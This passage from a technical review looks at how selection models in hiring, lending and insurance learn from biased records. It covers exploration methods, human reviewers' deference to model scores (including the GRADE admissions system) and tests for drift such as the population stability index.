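One comparison covered only applicants who got an interview. The researchers had each model pick the better half of them, along with a third model that imitated the recruiters. Of the applicants whom only the exploring model picked, 16.6% were hired, compared with 6.3% of those whom only the recruiter-imitating model picked. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters turned down for an interview.

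To include them, the researchers used inverse probability weighting, which produced the hiring rates in the table. The method is reliable only if recruiters didn't act on useful information missing from the data. That is plausible here, since the recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the researchers had.

The third approach tested this assumption. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot good applicants using information missing from the data, the few people approved by strict recruiters should have done better in their interviews than those approved by lenient ones, but they didn't. Among applicants who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter, 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model were hired, compared with 6.3% of those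 with low scores. This agrees with the other results, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Unlike Cowgill's experiment with software engineers, this study didn't give anyone an interview. A model could learn only from the applicants it selected who had also been interviewed by the recruiters. Li and colleagues use theatre graduates as an example. If the exploring model selects 50 of them and the company had interviewed five, the model gets only five outcomes. Its estimates for theatre graduates remain more uncertain than they would in real use, so it keeps giving them a large bonus in later rounds. If the five were also better than the other 45 in ways the file doesn't show, the model overestimates the whole group.

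So the 24.3% share might have fallen over time in real use. The researchers saw no downward trend over the 16 months, but they also saw no sign that either model had learned much from its new data. Using job offers as the outcome is another weakness, because managers decide who gets an offer and may share the recruiters' preferences. Job performance would have been a better outcome, but they had ratings for only 180 hires.

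The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which they knew every outcome. They made Black applicants steadily stronger during 2018, until all of them would have been hired if interviewed, and kept everybody else the same. The exploring model soon selected more Black applicants, at first because of the bonus and later because its predictions had improved. By the end, almost everyone it selected was Black. The ordinary model made the same shift much more slowly, because it rarely selected Black applicants and so had little data showing that they had improved. When the researchers made a minority group weaker instead, the exploring model sharply reduced its selections from that group. Real applicants are unlikely to change this much, but the simulation shows that exploration helps more when old records go out of date.

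### Investigating only the likeliest frauds

An insurer gets its labels from investigations, so exploring means investigating some claims that look honest. Revelas and colleagues ask what happens if the insurer doesn't explore. They assume that the probability of fraud is $g(X'\theta)$, where $X$ contains the claim's features, $\theta$ contains their weights, and $g$ is an increasing function such as the logistic function. A selection strategy is consistent if the insurer's estimate of $\theta$ converges to the true value as it investigates more claims.

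In the simulation, claims have two features that range from 0 to 1, and both true weights are 1. The insurer starts by guessing weights of 2 and 1 and always investigates the claim with the highest predicted risk, which always has both features at 1. After 1,000 investigations, the insurer knows the fraud rate of such claims very well, but it has learned only that the two weights add up to 2. Its estimates end up at roughly 1.5 and 0.5, which fit the data as well as the true weights, so investigating more of these claims can't reveal the error. With these estimates, the insurer would put the fraud risk at 82% for a claim with only the first feature and 62% for one with only the second, when both are really 73%.

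Revelas and colleagues propose choosing claims at random, with probabilities proportional to their predicted risk. In the same simulation, this produced a varied set of claims, and the estimates converged to the true weights.

They haven't proved that selecting claims in proportion to risk is consistent, so the evidence for it is the simulations. They do prove that if an insurer selects claims using only its past data, it can update its estimates as if it had chosen the claims at random. They also prove that a strategy is consistent if an endless record of its investigations would determine $\theta$. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a strategy is consistent if the average of $XX'$ over the investigated claims converges to an invertible matrix, which roughly means that the claims have to keep varying in every direction.

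The result on updating also means that an organisation can fit the model without weights like Stripe's if the model's formula is right and selection depends only on recorded data. Weights are still useful when the formula is only an approximation, as it usually is, and for measuring precision and recall.

A real insurer would probably learn more than the simulation suggests, because it has to choose from the claims that arrive each week, and these vary, while the simulated insurer could always find a claim with both features at their maximum. Selecting claims in proportion to their predicted risk catches less fraud in the short run. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and the predicted risk is 50% for one and 5% for each of the other nine. If it always picks the riskiest claim, it finds an average of 0.5 frauds per investigation. With proportional selection, it picks that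 claim 53% of the time and finds an average of only 0.29.

The researchers also compared their method with Thompson sampling, a standard way to explore. Their version divides claims into 50 classes, draws a plausible fraud rate for each class at random, and investigates a claim from the class with the highest draw. It quickly identified the classes with a lot of fraud but was slow to learn about classes with little, because it rarely chose them. The comparison favours the proportional method because the simulated fraud followed exactly the formula that method assumes.

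### Keeping the losses within limits

An organisation can also decide in advance how much exploration may cost. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, set a cap $\alpha$ on the share of approved applicants who fail. Their method separates types of applicant that already have enough outcomes from those that don't. The lender uses its model for the well-known types, under a stricter cap $\alpha_0$. If it approves $n$ of these people, it can also approve

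$$m = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_0}{1 - \alpha}\, n$$

people of the little-known types. With a cap of 15% overall and 10% for the well-known types, a lender that approves 850 well-known applicants can explore with 50 others. Even if all 50 default, there are at most 135 defaults among 900 loans, which is exactly 15%.

Every little-known type must have some chance of selection, but the chances needn't be equal. The lender can favour people the model rates well. It can also adjust the chances so that each group's share of the exploratory loans matches its share of the little-known applicants. Keswani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method stays under the cap in every round. They also prove that, on already well-known types, the model does about as well for each group as any earlier model did, and that it eventually comes close to the best model the cap allows. These guarantees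 hold only with very large rounds, existing decisions that meet the cap, and outcomes that arrive before the next round begins. The last condition is hard for a lender to satisfy.

They tested the method on census data from California, using an income above $50,000 as a proxy for repayment. With fairness rules for both ordinary and exploratory approvals, the simulated lender earned an average of 74,100 per round, compared with 71,100 for a similar model that didn't explore. The gap between the shares of Black and white good payers approved was 6 points with exploration and 11 without. Each difference is smaller than the larger of its two reported standard errors, so the safest conclusion is that exploration under the cap did no visible harm to revenue.

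*Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) limits the risk by setting a floor below the cut-off. The lender approves some applicants between the two but none below the floor, and moves the floor as its estimates change. This avoids the worst risks, but if a model badly underrates a group, its members may fall below the floor and can't be approved until it moves. The floor also doesn't guarantee any particular limit on losses. When Keswani and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on the census data, 35% of the approved applicants failed and the lender lost money.

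*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) describes a related design that limits exploration to applicants whose confidence interval includes the cut-off, and samples from them at random until the budget runs out. Group B would qualify with two successes out of five, because its true rate could easily be above 0.50. A group with 400 successes out of 1,000 has the same score of 0.40 but wouldn't qualify, because there is little left to learn about its true rate.

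Yang and colleagues also suggest cheaper tests, such as a small loan, a credit card with a low limit, or an internship. Suppose a lender makes 50 test loans of $5,000, 20 borrowers default, and the lender loses half of each defaulted loan. The test costs $50,000. If the same 20 people defaulted on loans of $500, it would cost $5,000. However, some people who repay $500 would default on $5,000. If eight of the 20 are like this, the repayment rate is 76% for small loans but 60% for full loans. The lender would have to follow up with some full loans to measure the difference. In Yang and colleagues' theoretical model, such partial tests correct biased data more slowly than full approvals, but cost less under certain conditions.

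### Who bears the risk

How much an organisation can afford to explore depends on what a wrong guess costs, and some of that cost falls on other people.

| Setting | What a wrong guess costs | Who bears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card payment | The refunded payment | The shop |
| Loan | The unpaid balance and a damaged credit record | The lender and the borrower |
| Job interview | Staff time and an interview slot | The employer and the applicant who missed out |
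| Insurance investigation | Staff time, delay and suspicion | The insurer and the honest claimant |

Interviewing an applicant the model would reject costs little, but giving one a full-size loan is expensive. The loans that the lender Monedo approved at random in Spain, for example, went bad far more often than its normal ones. Some decisions, such as those in debt collection, fall in between. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, making 8% of decisions exploratory lowered the collector's score by about 0.5%, though the researchers haven't evaluated the effect on the cash collected at full settlement.

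When Stripe lets suspected fraud through as a test, the shop has to return the money if the cardholder disputes the payment. A payment company that runs this kind of test is therefore spending its customers' money, unless it covers the losses.

The strongest ethical objection concerns loans, which can harm borrowers who are unable to repay them, as Keswani and colleagues acknowledge. A default gives the lender useful data but leaves the borrower with debt and a worse credit score. Lenders therefore have good reason to keep test loans small and to explore near the cut-off, even where larger tests would teach them more. A lender could also agree in advance not to report defaults on test loans to credit bureaus, although this would remove only part of the harm.

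Some people will also find it unfair if a random draw gives a loan to only one of two applicants with identical files. This objection is fairly weak near the cut-off, where the model's scores don't reliably separate applicants who deserve approval from those who don't. It is stronger when places are limited. Li and colleagues kept the number of interviews fixed, so every applicant who got an interview because of a bonus displaced somebody with a better predicted chance.

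The legal risk depends mainly on whether exploration uses group membership. Li and colleagues explain that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission looks for different treatment of applicants because of their group, and for success rates that differ substantially between groups. European Union law has similar rules against direct and indirect discrimination. Approving a flat random share of applicants below the cut-off treats them all alike. The exploring model in the hiring study used race, ethnicity and gender, as does the version of Keswani and colleagues' method that adjusts each group's chances.

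When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell from 24% to 14%, which was still above the recruiters' share, and hiring rates dropped only slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, because most applicants were Asian and, once the model couldn't see that, their varied education and work histories earned them larger exploration bonuses.

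The researchers also tried a quota that made the ordinary model select each group in proportion to its share of applicants. About 10% of the people it selected would have been hired, no better than among the recruiters' picks. The researchers attribute this to the quota forcing the model to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every 100 applications, whether that batch contained several strong candidates or none.

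## Keeping reviewers' judgments independent of the model

Random approval shows an organisation how some of the people its model would reject turn out. Human reviewers can provide the same information when they override a rejection, and their approvals can serve as labels where outcomes are missing or arrive too late. Both uses assume that reviewers make up their own minds. If they see the model's score first and go along with it, the model's judgment is recorded as a human decision.

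### Two rounds of following the score

Suppose a share $d$ of reviewers follow the model's recommendation and the rest judge alone. If the model recommends approving a share $m$ of some type of applicant, and independent reviewers would approve a share $h$, the recorded approval rate is

$$r = d\,m + (1-d)\,h$$

Say an employer's old staff approved 20% of applicants without a degree, and the model learned to recommend the same share. The current reviewers don't share the old staff's preference for degrees and would approve 50% if they judged without the model. The employer uses approvals as the training label, so each retrained model recommends approval at the rate in the latest records.

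| | $d = 0.2$ | $d = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's rate at the start | 20% | 20% |
| Recorded rate, round 1 | 44% | 23% |
| Recorded rate, round 2 | 48.8% | 25.7% |

Each round multiplies the remaining gap to 50% by $d$. With $d$ at 0.2, the first round gives $0.2 \times 20 + 0.8 \times 50 = 44\%$, and after two rounds the old preference has almost gone. With $d$ at 0.9, it has barely changed by then, and the employer needs seven rounds to close half the gap.

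The model may also exaggerate what it learns. If it recommends whichever decision is more common for a type of file, then at a recorded rate of 44% it will recommend rejecting everyone without a degree. The next recorded rate is 40% if $d$ is 0.2 and 5% if $d$ is 0.9.

Deference also makes the model look better than it is. If the independent reviewers' choices are unrelated to the recommendations, reviewers and model agree on 60% of these applicants in the first round when $d$ is 0.2 and on 95% when it is 0.9, even though the model is equally wrong in both cases.

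Training on outcomes avoids only part of the problem. The model would reject 80 out of 100 applicants without a degree. Reviewers override 32 of those rejections when $d$ is 0.2 but only four when it is 0.9, and four outcomes are so few that bad luck could lead the model to keep rejecting a group.

### How closely people follow recommendations

Cowgill found that screeners deferred to the machine, and a larger experiment gives an idea of how much. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates had similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant picked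 that person. In each of the remaining 1,526 scenarios, the participant had therefore picked either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse.

Participants did the first scenario without AI and the others with simulated recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. These are the results for the highly paid jobs:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
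| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Solving the formula for $d$ gives $(r-h)/(m-h)$. For severe bias, this is about 0.81 in either direction, and for moderate bias it is about 1. In the low-paid jobs, the values for severe bias are roughly 0.7. So $d = 0.9$ is plausible.

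The experiment probably overstates deference in careful professional work, because the candidates were equally good and participants lost nothing by following the AI. Participants were also short of time and had no stake in the result. However, hiring experience made no clear difference, and even participants who called the recommendations poor or unimportant still moved towards them in some conditions.

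### Better models, less effort

Retraining can itself change $d$. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua paid 181 professional recruiters to judge from 44 job applications each whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The right answers were known because the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was. The main results cover the last 32 applications, after a practice period with feedback.

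| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, a difference too large to be due to chance. The evidence that they also made better decisions is weak. The gap of one percentage point could easily be due to chance, and a score that accounted for the recruiters' confidence showed only a borderline advantage. The 53% is also odd, because if following means making the same decision as the AI, these recruiters must have caught about 95% of its mistakes to reach 75% accuracy.

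Neither group did as well as the better AI would have done alone, so an employer that cared only about the current round would want its recruiters to follow the 85% accurate AI more often. But it would then have fewer independent judgments to retrain on, and the AI's remaining mistakes would go into the records as human decisions. If retraining makes a model more accurate and reviewers respond as these recruiters did, $d$ rises from round to round.

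### Judgments that drift towards the model

The formula also treats $h$, the rate at which reviewers would approve on their own, as fixed. Glickman and Sharot (2024) found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that it can change. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

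The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. It wasn't biased by design, since it was 96% accurate when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it called every set sad. When the labels were accurate apart from the same three-point bias, it reproduced the bias without adding to it. The employer's model made the same kind of error when it turned a 44% approval rate into blanket rejection.

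A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change their mind. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly for retraining, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also changed. The share of these first answers that were "sad" rose from 49.9% before they worked with the network to 61.4% in the last block of trials, three quarters of the way to the network's own rate.

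People who saw other people's answers instead didn't drift this way, and switched in only 11% of disagreements. Part of the difference came from the label, since people switched in 32% of disagreements when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots was going right. An accurate algorithm improved their unaided estimates, while a biased one made those estimates more biased. The researchers measured the same amount of influence from both algorithms, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more. So an organisation can't find out by asking its reviewers how much they defer to the model.

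Judgments of faces seen for half a second are easily swayed, and reviewers with a full file and clear criteria may drift less. But the finding means hiding the score on one case doesn't undo the effect of the hundreds of scores a reviewer has already seen.

### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

A model trained on people's decisions can also help them notice what is wrong with those decisions. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments on this, with more than 6,000 participants according to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*. In the first, participants saw the star ratings and hosts' names for Airbnb listings and rated how likely they were to rent each one. The names were distinctively African American or white. The researchers then told participants how a host's race might bias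 such ratings, showed them a set of ratings, and asked how likely it was that race had influenced them.

Each participant saw their own ratings, labelled either as their own or as an algorithm's. Participants found more bias when they thought an algorithm had produced the ratings. The result was similar for age, gender and attractiveness, and it held when participants could earn a bonus for accurate answers.

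In the last experiment described in Morewedge's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* (Boston University), participants could correct the ratings. They were more likely to do so if the researchers had attributed the ratings to an algorithm trained on the participants' own decisions, and the corrected ratings were less biased. Morewedge's explanation is that people judge themselves by their intentions ("I wasn't thinking about race") but judge an algorithm, like another person, by its results.

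Differences in what participants knew may explain why this seems to contradict the résumé experiment, where people copied a biased AI. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw a few recommendations at a time and believed the study was about efficiency. Celiktutan and colleagues' participants looked back over a whole set of ratings and knew which bias to look for. Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they had noticed the bias.

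An employer could use both findings by hiding the score while reviewers decide and later showing them how a model trained on their decisions treats different groups. However, none of these experiments involved retraining a selection model, and in Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own*, Morewedge describes the work as early. Participants also saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in an algorithm's, so a summary of a colleague's decisions might work as well.

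### GRADE at the University of Texas

For seven years, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model trained on past approvals, and reviewers could see its scores. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe training it on 1,467 PhD applications from 2009 to 2012. The model predicted whether the admissions committee would admit an applicant and converted the prediction to the reviewers' 0-to-5 scale.

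In the 2012 trial of GRADE, the committee didn't see its scores, so the reviewers' judgments stayed independent of the model. Every file got one full review, and the department skipped further reviews if the reviewer and GRADE both favoured rejection. This cut the number of reviews by 24%.

In 2013 the reviewers saw each applicant's GRADE score, with a list of the strongest and weakest points in the file. Only the 148 applicants in the middle range needed a full review. For the 27 with the highest scores and the 413 with the lowest, a reviewer only checked the score and looked for things the model couldn't read, such as publications and awards. Reviewers who agreed with the score didn't have to enter their own, and the paper treats theirs as equal to GRADE's in these cases. The new process needed 71% fewer full reviews per applicant than in 2011, and an estimated 145 hours of work instead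 of 549.

The procedure also gave busy professors a good reason to let a low score stand. Checking a score took about four minutes, but a reviewer who disagreed with it had to do a full review, which took about 20.

Waters and Miikkulainen expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions added labelled data, and thought that later committees could check even more files instead of reviewing them. In the formula, this would raise $d$ while feeding $r$ back into the model. Reviewers' deference could also affect the test results. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly, but the people who made those decisions had seen its predictions, and a model that rejected everyone would have scored 84.4%. The paper doesn't estimate how much the reviewers deferred. The 2012 season could have provided a comparison, but the published accuracy figures are for 2013.

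The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that the department announced this in a tweet that December, during a talk on the system by Waters and Miikkulainen. The tweet mentioned the risk of encoding bias, but a later statement said the system had become hard to maintain. The university stressed that at least one person had looked at every application. Steve Rolston, who chaired physics at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that this wasn't a convincing safeguard, because knowing that an algorithm had rejected an applicant would inevitably affect how a reader saw the file.

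Miikkulainen defended the system by saying that it gave gender and ethnic origin zero weight when the researchers included those features. That is weak evidence of fairness. GRADE's fitting method drops most features, keeping only 58 of 427, and it can drop gender or ethnicity because other features, such as the applicant's previous university, carry the same information. The case doesn't prove that GRADE entrenched a preference, but the department couldn't rule that out using decisions reviewers made while they could see the scores.

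### What independence costs

The easiest measure is to record the model's score and whether the reviewer saw it before deciding, which takes one or two extra database columns. Without this record, an organisation can't separate independent labels from the rest when it retrains, though keeping it doesn't make reviewers more independent.

The employer also cannot reliably work backwards from the recorded rate. Solving the formula for the independent rate gives $h = (r - dm)/(1-d)$. With $d$ at 0.9, dividing by 0.1 multiplies any error in the recorded rate by ten. The employer's recorded rate of 23% correctly gives 50%, but a recorded rate of 25% would give 70%.

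**Hiding the score on a random share of cases** avoids this calculation, because the employer can measure $h$ directly on those cases and then estimate $d$. If reviewers approve 50% of cases when the score is hidden and 23% when it is visible, and the model's rate is 20%, then $d$ is $(23-50)/(20-50) = 0.9$. Wilson and colleagues similarly measured the AI's influence by comparing choices with and without recommendations, although their participants always did the scenario without AI first.

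By GRADE's figures, hiding the scores of a random 10% of the department's 588 applicants would have added about 18 hours of reviewing, for a total of 163, still far below 549. About 44 files would have needed a full review without GRADE's help, which takes about 27 minutes, instead of a four-minute check, and 15 full reviews would have taken slightly longer. With 59 hidden files and an admission rate of 16%, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points, so only a large difference would be detectable. Five years of hidden files would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

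A reviewer who can't see the model's score may still reject the applicant, and the outcome will then be missing. Approving applicants at random avoids this problem for those approved.

**Having reviewers judge before they see the score** produces an independent label for every case. The organisation stores the first answer for training and lets the reviewer revise it for the actual decision. In Glickman and Sharot's study, storing only the final answers would have turned a third of the disagreements with the network into agreement. But the first answers also drifted, which limits this method. An organisation can check for drift by giving some of the same files to staff who have never worked with the model. The main drawback is that reviewers can no longer skim the easy files. The department's 2012 procedure, which worked roughly like this, saved 24% of reviews, compared with 71% once reviewers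 saw the scores.

**A second reader** can catch individual mistakes if, as in a noise audit, they see neither the model's score nor the first reader's decision. If both readers see the score and each independently follows it 90% of the time, both follow it on 81% of files, so they agree on at least that many even if the model is wrong. Second readers can add up to twice the reading time, so it makes sense to use them on a sample. The two readers will often disagree even when neither has made a mistake. At Texas, two people's scores for the same file were within 0.2 points of each other only about half the time.

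Adding reviewers doesn't remove a bias they all share, so Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, advise against treating the pooled decisions of the reviewers under evaluation as the truth. They suggest using a small set of carefully judged cases instead, for instance from a panel of senior recruiters with no time limit. The panel doesn't have to judge the same files as the ordinary reviewers. An analyst trains a model on a reviewer's past decisions, adjusts it so that training adds no group bias of its own, and then uses the panel's cases to check whether the model makes more errors for one group than another. In tests on several kinds of data and bias, the method did as well as the alternatives or better.

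Such a panel would need 150 hours if three people each spent half an hour on each of 100 files, which is more than the department spent on its whole 2013 season. The panel also has to work without the model's scores, and its members may have prejudices of their own. If the reviewers could see the model's score when they made their past decisions, the method will measure the combined bias of the reviewers and the model.

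Some interventions try to weaken deference without hiding anything from reviewers. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, people judged whether two photographs showed the same person after seeing an algorithm's answer. That answer shifted their threshold for saying "same person" by 0.45 when they knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy, by 0.25 when they were told it was 95% accurate, and by 0.16 when they were told it was 65% accurate. The 0.45 figure comes from a separate study, so other differences may have contributed. Stating the error rate is easy, but it didn't stop the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study from following the better AI most of the time.

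Bias training has less support. Some participants in Wilson and colleagues' study took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés. Their choices were about 13% less stereotypical for some groups, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and there was no clear sign that the test made people follow the AI less.

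## Detecting changes in the applicants and in what predicts success

Random approvals and independent reviews improve an organisation's records, but the records still describe past applicants. A lender that waits a year for each outcome always trains on people who applied at least a year ago. If the economy or the applicants have changed since then, its model can fit the records well and still score today's applicants inaccurately.

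### What can change

The joint distribution of features and outcomes has two factors:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

In a population change, the mix of applicants changes, but applicants with given features turn out as they did before:

$$P_{t+1}(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_{t+1}(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$$

When a lender starts advertising to students, its applicants change, but what predicts repayment stays the same if the students repay at the same rate as earlier borrowers with the same files. A similar change may occur on a payment site every Sunday, when people buy different things, if each type of purchase is no more likely to be fraudulent than on a Tuesday.

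In a change of base rate, the share of good outcomes changes, while good and bad applicants each look the same as before:

$$P_{t+1}(Y) \neq P_t(Y), \qquad P_{t+1}(X \mid Y) = P_t(X \mid Y)$$

A recession that doubles every borrower's odds of default would have this effect. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes the same effect in online shopping. Fraudsters constantly test a shop's defences, and when they find a loophole, they place many more orders.

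Concept drift means that applicants with the same features now turn out differently:

$$P_{t+1}(Y \mid X) \neq P_t(Y \mid X)$$

For example, hotel workers may repay as reliably as office workers until tourism collapses. In payments, thieves who used to buy expensive phones may switch to small purchases, which makes small purchases riskier than before.

A change in the base rate also alters $P(Y \mid X)$, but is easy to correct for. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and the model correctly gives one payment a 10% chance of fraud. If the base rate rises to 2%, the odds of fraud roughly double for every payment, and this payment's probability rises to about 18%. The ranking from safest to riskiest stays the same, so the site only has to adjust the probabilities. When tourism collapses, however, the lender's ranking itself is wrong. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift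 in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) therefore checks a credit model's ranking separately from its probabilities.

*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) links sudden drift to new regulation, recurring drift to the seasons, and gradual drift to long economic cycles.

### One rise in defaults, three explanations

Suppose a lender receives 500 strong and 500 weak applications in a year. It approves 90% of the strong applicants and 30% of the weak ones, and 4% of its strong borrowers default, compared with 12% of its weak ones. That gives an overall default rate of 6%. The next year, the rate is 8%. Any of these changes could explain it:

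| | Strong and weak applicants | Approval rates | Default rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 500 and 500 | 90% and 30% | 4% and 12% |
| The world changed | 500 and 500 | 90% and 30% | 6% and 14% |
| Different people applied | 250 and 750 | 90% and 30% | 4% and 12% |
| The lender loosened its approval rule | 500 and 500 | 90% and 90% | 4% and 12% |

The lender can break its default rate down by type of borrower to see whether borrowers of the same type now default at a different rate. But its loan records can't show whether the mix of applicants changed or the lender approved more of the weak ones, because half of the borrowers are weak in both cases. To distinguish the two, it needs rejected applicants' files and a dated record of its approval rules.

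Research data often lack both. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a model on loans made before 2010 and tests it on each year from 2010 to 2018. The dataset contains 1,347,681 loans, but only ones that the lender granted. If the borrowers change from one year to the next, the cause could be a change in who applied or in whom the lender approved.

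Breaking down the default rate also fails if reviewers use information that isn't in the file. In the first section's example, the repayment rate for one type of file falls from 94% to 80% when the lender drops its interviews. This looks exactly like concept drift, even though neither the applicants nor the economy has got worse.

Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, proposes a fixed order for checking the possible explanations. The framework uses the KS statistic, a common measure of how well a credit model separates good payers from defaulters. It is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of the two groups. When it falls, the bank takes these steps:

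1. It resamples the data many times to see whether the fall is larger than chance and exceeds the bank's tolerance, for example 20%.
2. It reweights the old data to match the current mix of products and sales channels, and recalculates the old KS statistic.
3. It trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, uses the result to reweight the old data so that the features match too, and recalculates again.
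4. It treats any large gap that remains as a problem with the model.

In one of Wang's simulations, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5% although the model was as good as before. Reweighting the old data to match the new population gave 20.7%, so the change in the population explained the fall. In another simulation, where the model had deteriorated, the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. The reweighted old data still gave 75.4%, so a change in the population did not explain that fall.

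The framework hasn't been tested on real loans. In the second simulation, the features had the same distribution in both periods by design, yet the classifier scored 0.644 at telling the periods apart, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier can therefore indicate a population change that didn't happen. And if loan officers stopped interviewing applicants, the effect would remain after step 3 and the bank would mistakenly attribute it to the model.

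### The population stability index

Banks don't have to wait for outcomes to see whether the applicants have changed. Their usual measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now, $p_j$, with the share when they built the model, $q_j$:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_j (p_j - q_j) \ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose each of five bands held 20% of applicants when the bank built its model, and the bands now hold 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.

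| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Second | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Fourth | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Highest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |

The index is about 0.135. By custom, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for a closer look, and anything higher may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example that Lewis published in 1994. Lewis didn't link them to any defined amount of change or to the number of applicants.

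The number of applicants greatly affects the index. When Potgieter and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 applicants from an unchanged population and sorted them into ten bands, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials. With 500 applicants and a real change worth 0.10, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of trials. The researchers treat this as a failure to detect the change, but a rule that ignores changes below 0.25 should ignore one of 0.10, so the false alarms with 50 applicants are the clearer fault.

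If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands. With five bands, chance alone takes the index above 0.19 in 5% of samples of 50 people, and above 0.00095 in 5% of samples of 10,000. An index of 0.135 is therefore above this 5% threshold for any bank with more than about 70 applicants.

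A change can be statistically significant but too small to matter. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of 100,000 customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard statistical test firmly rejects the hypothesis of no change, but few bankers would rebuild a model because of such a small shift.

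The index also doesn't show the direction of the change. In the example, the applicants' scores improved, but the index would still be 0.135 if the five shares were in the opposite order. It doesn't show the cause either. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that looks up everybody's credit record for marketing. This adds one credit enquiry to everyone's file, so a model that counts enquiries rates people as riskier, although they are as likely to repay as before.

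A bank that calculates the index only on approved applicants can push it up by changing its own approval policy, even if the applicants stay the same. Say 200 people apply in each of five score bands every year. At first the bank approves everyone in the top three bands, so each band supplies a third of its 600 borrowers. Then it raises the cut-off and approves only 50 people from the lowest of the three. The three bands now supply 11%, 44% and 44% of its 450 borrowers. The index is 0.31 for borrowers, which is high enough to suggest rebuilding the model, but zero for all applicants.

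The index for approved applicants can also fail to show a real change. If the number of applicants scoring below the cut-off doubles, it doesn't move. A bank should therefore calculate the index on everyone who applies, and use the approved-applicant index only to see the effect of its own rules.

### How approvals make a good predictor look weak

Selection can also make a model fit worse when neither the applicants nor the world has changed. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in five equal groups, ranked by how well they have paid past bills. From the worst group to the best, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% would repay a loan. Half of each group have lived at their address for a long time, and their repayment rate is 10 percentage points higher than that of the other half. The lender approves the best two groups and ignores time at address.

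When credit analysts choose features for a model, they often use the information value, which has the same form as the population stability index. It compares the share of good payers in each group, $g_j$, with the share of defaulters, $b_j$:

$$\text{IV} = \sum_j (g_j - b_j)\ln\frac{g_j}{b_j}$$

Du Pisanie and colleagues quote a rule of thumb under which a feature is weak if it scores between 0.02 and 0.1, medium between 0.1 and 0.3, and strong above 0.3.

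| Feature | Information value, all applicants | Information value, approved applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
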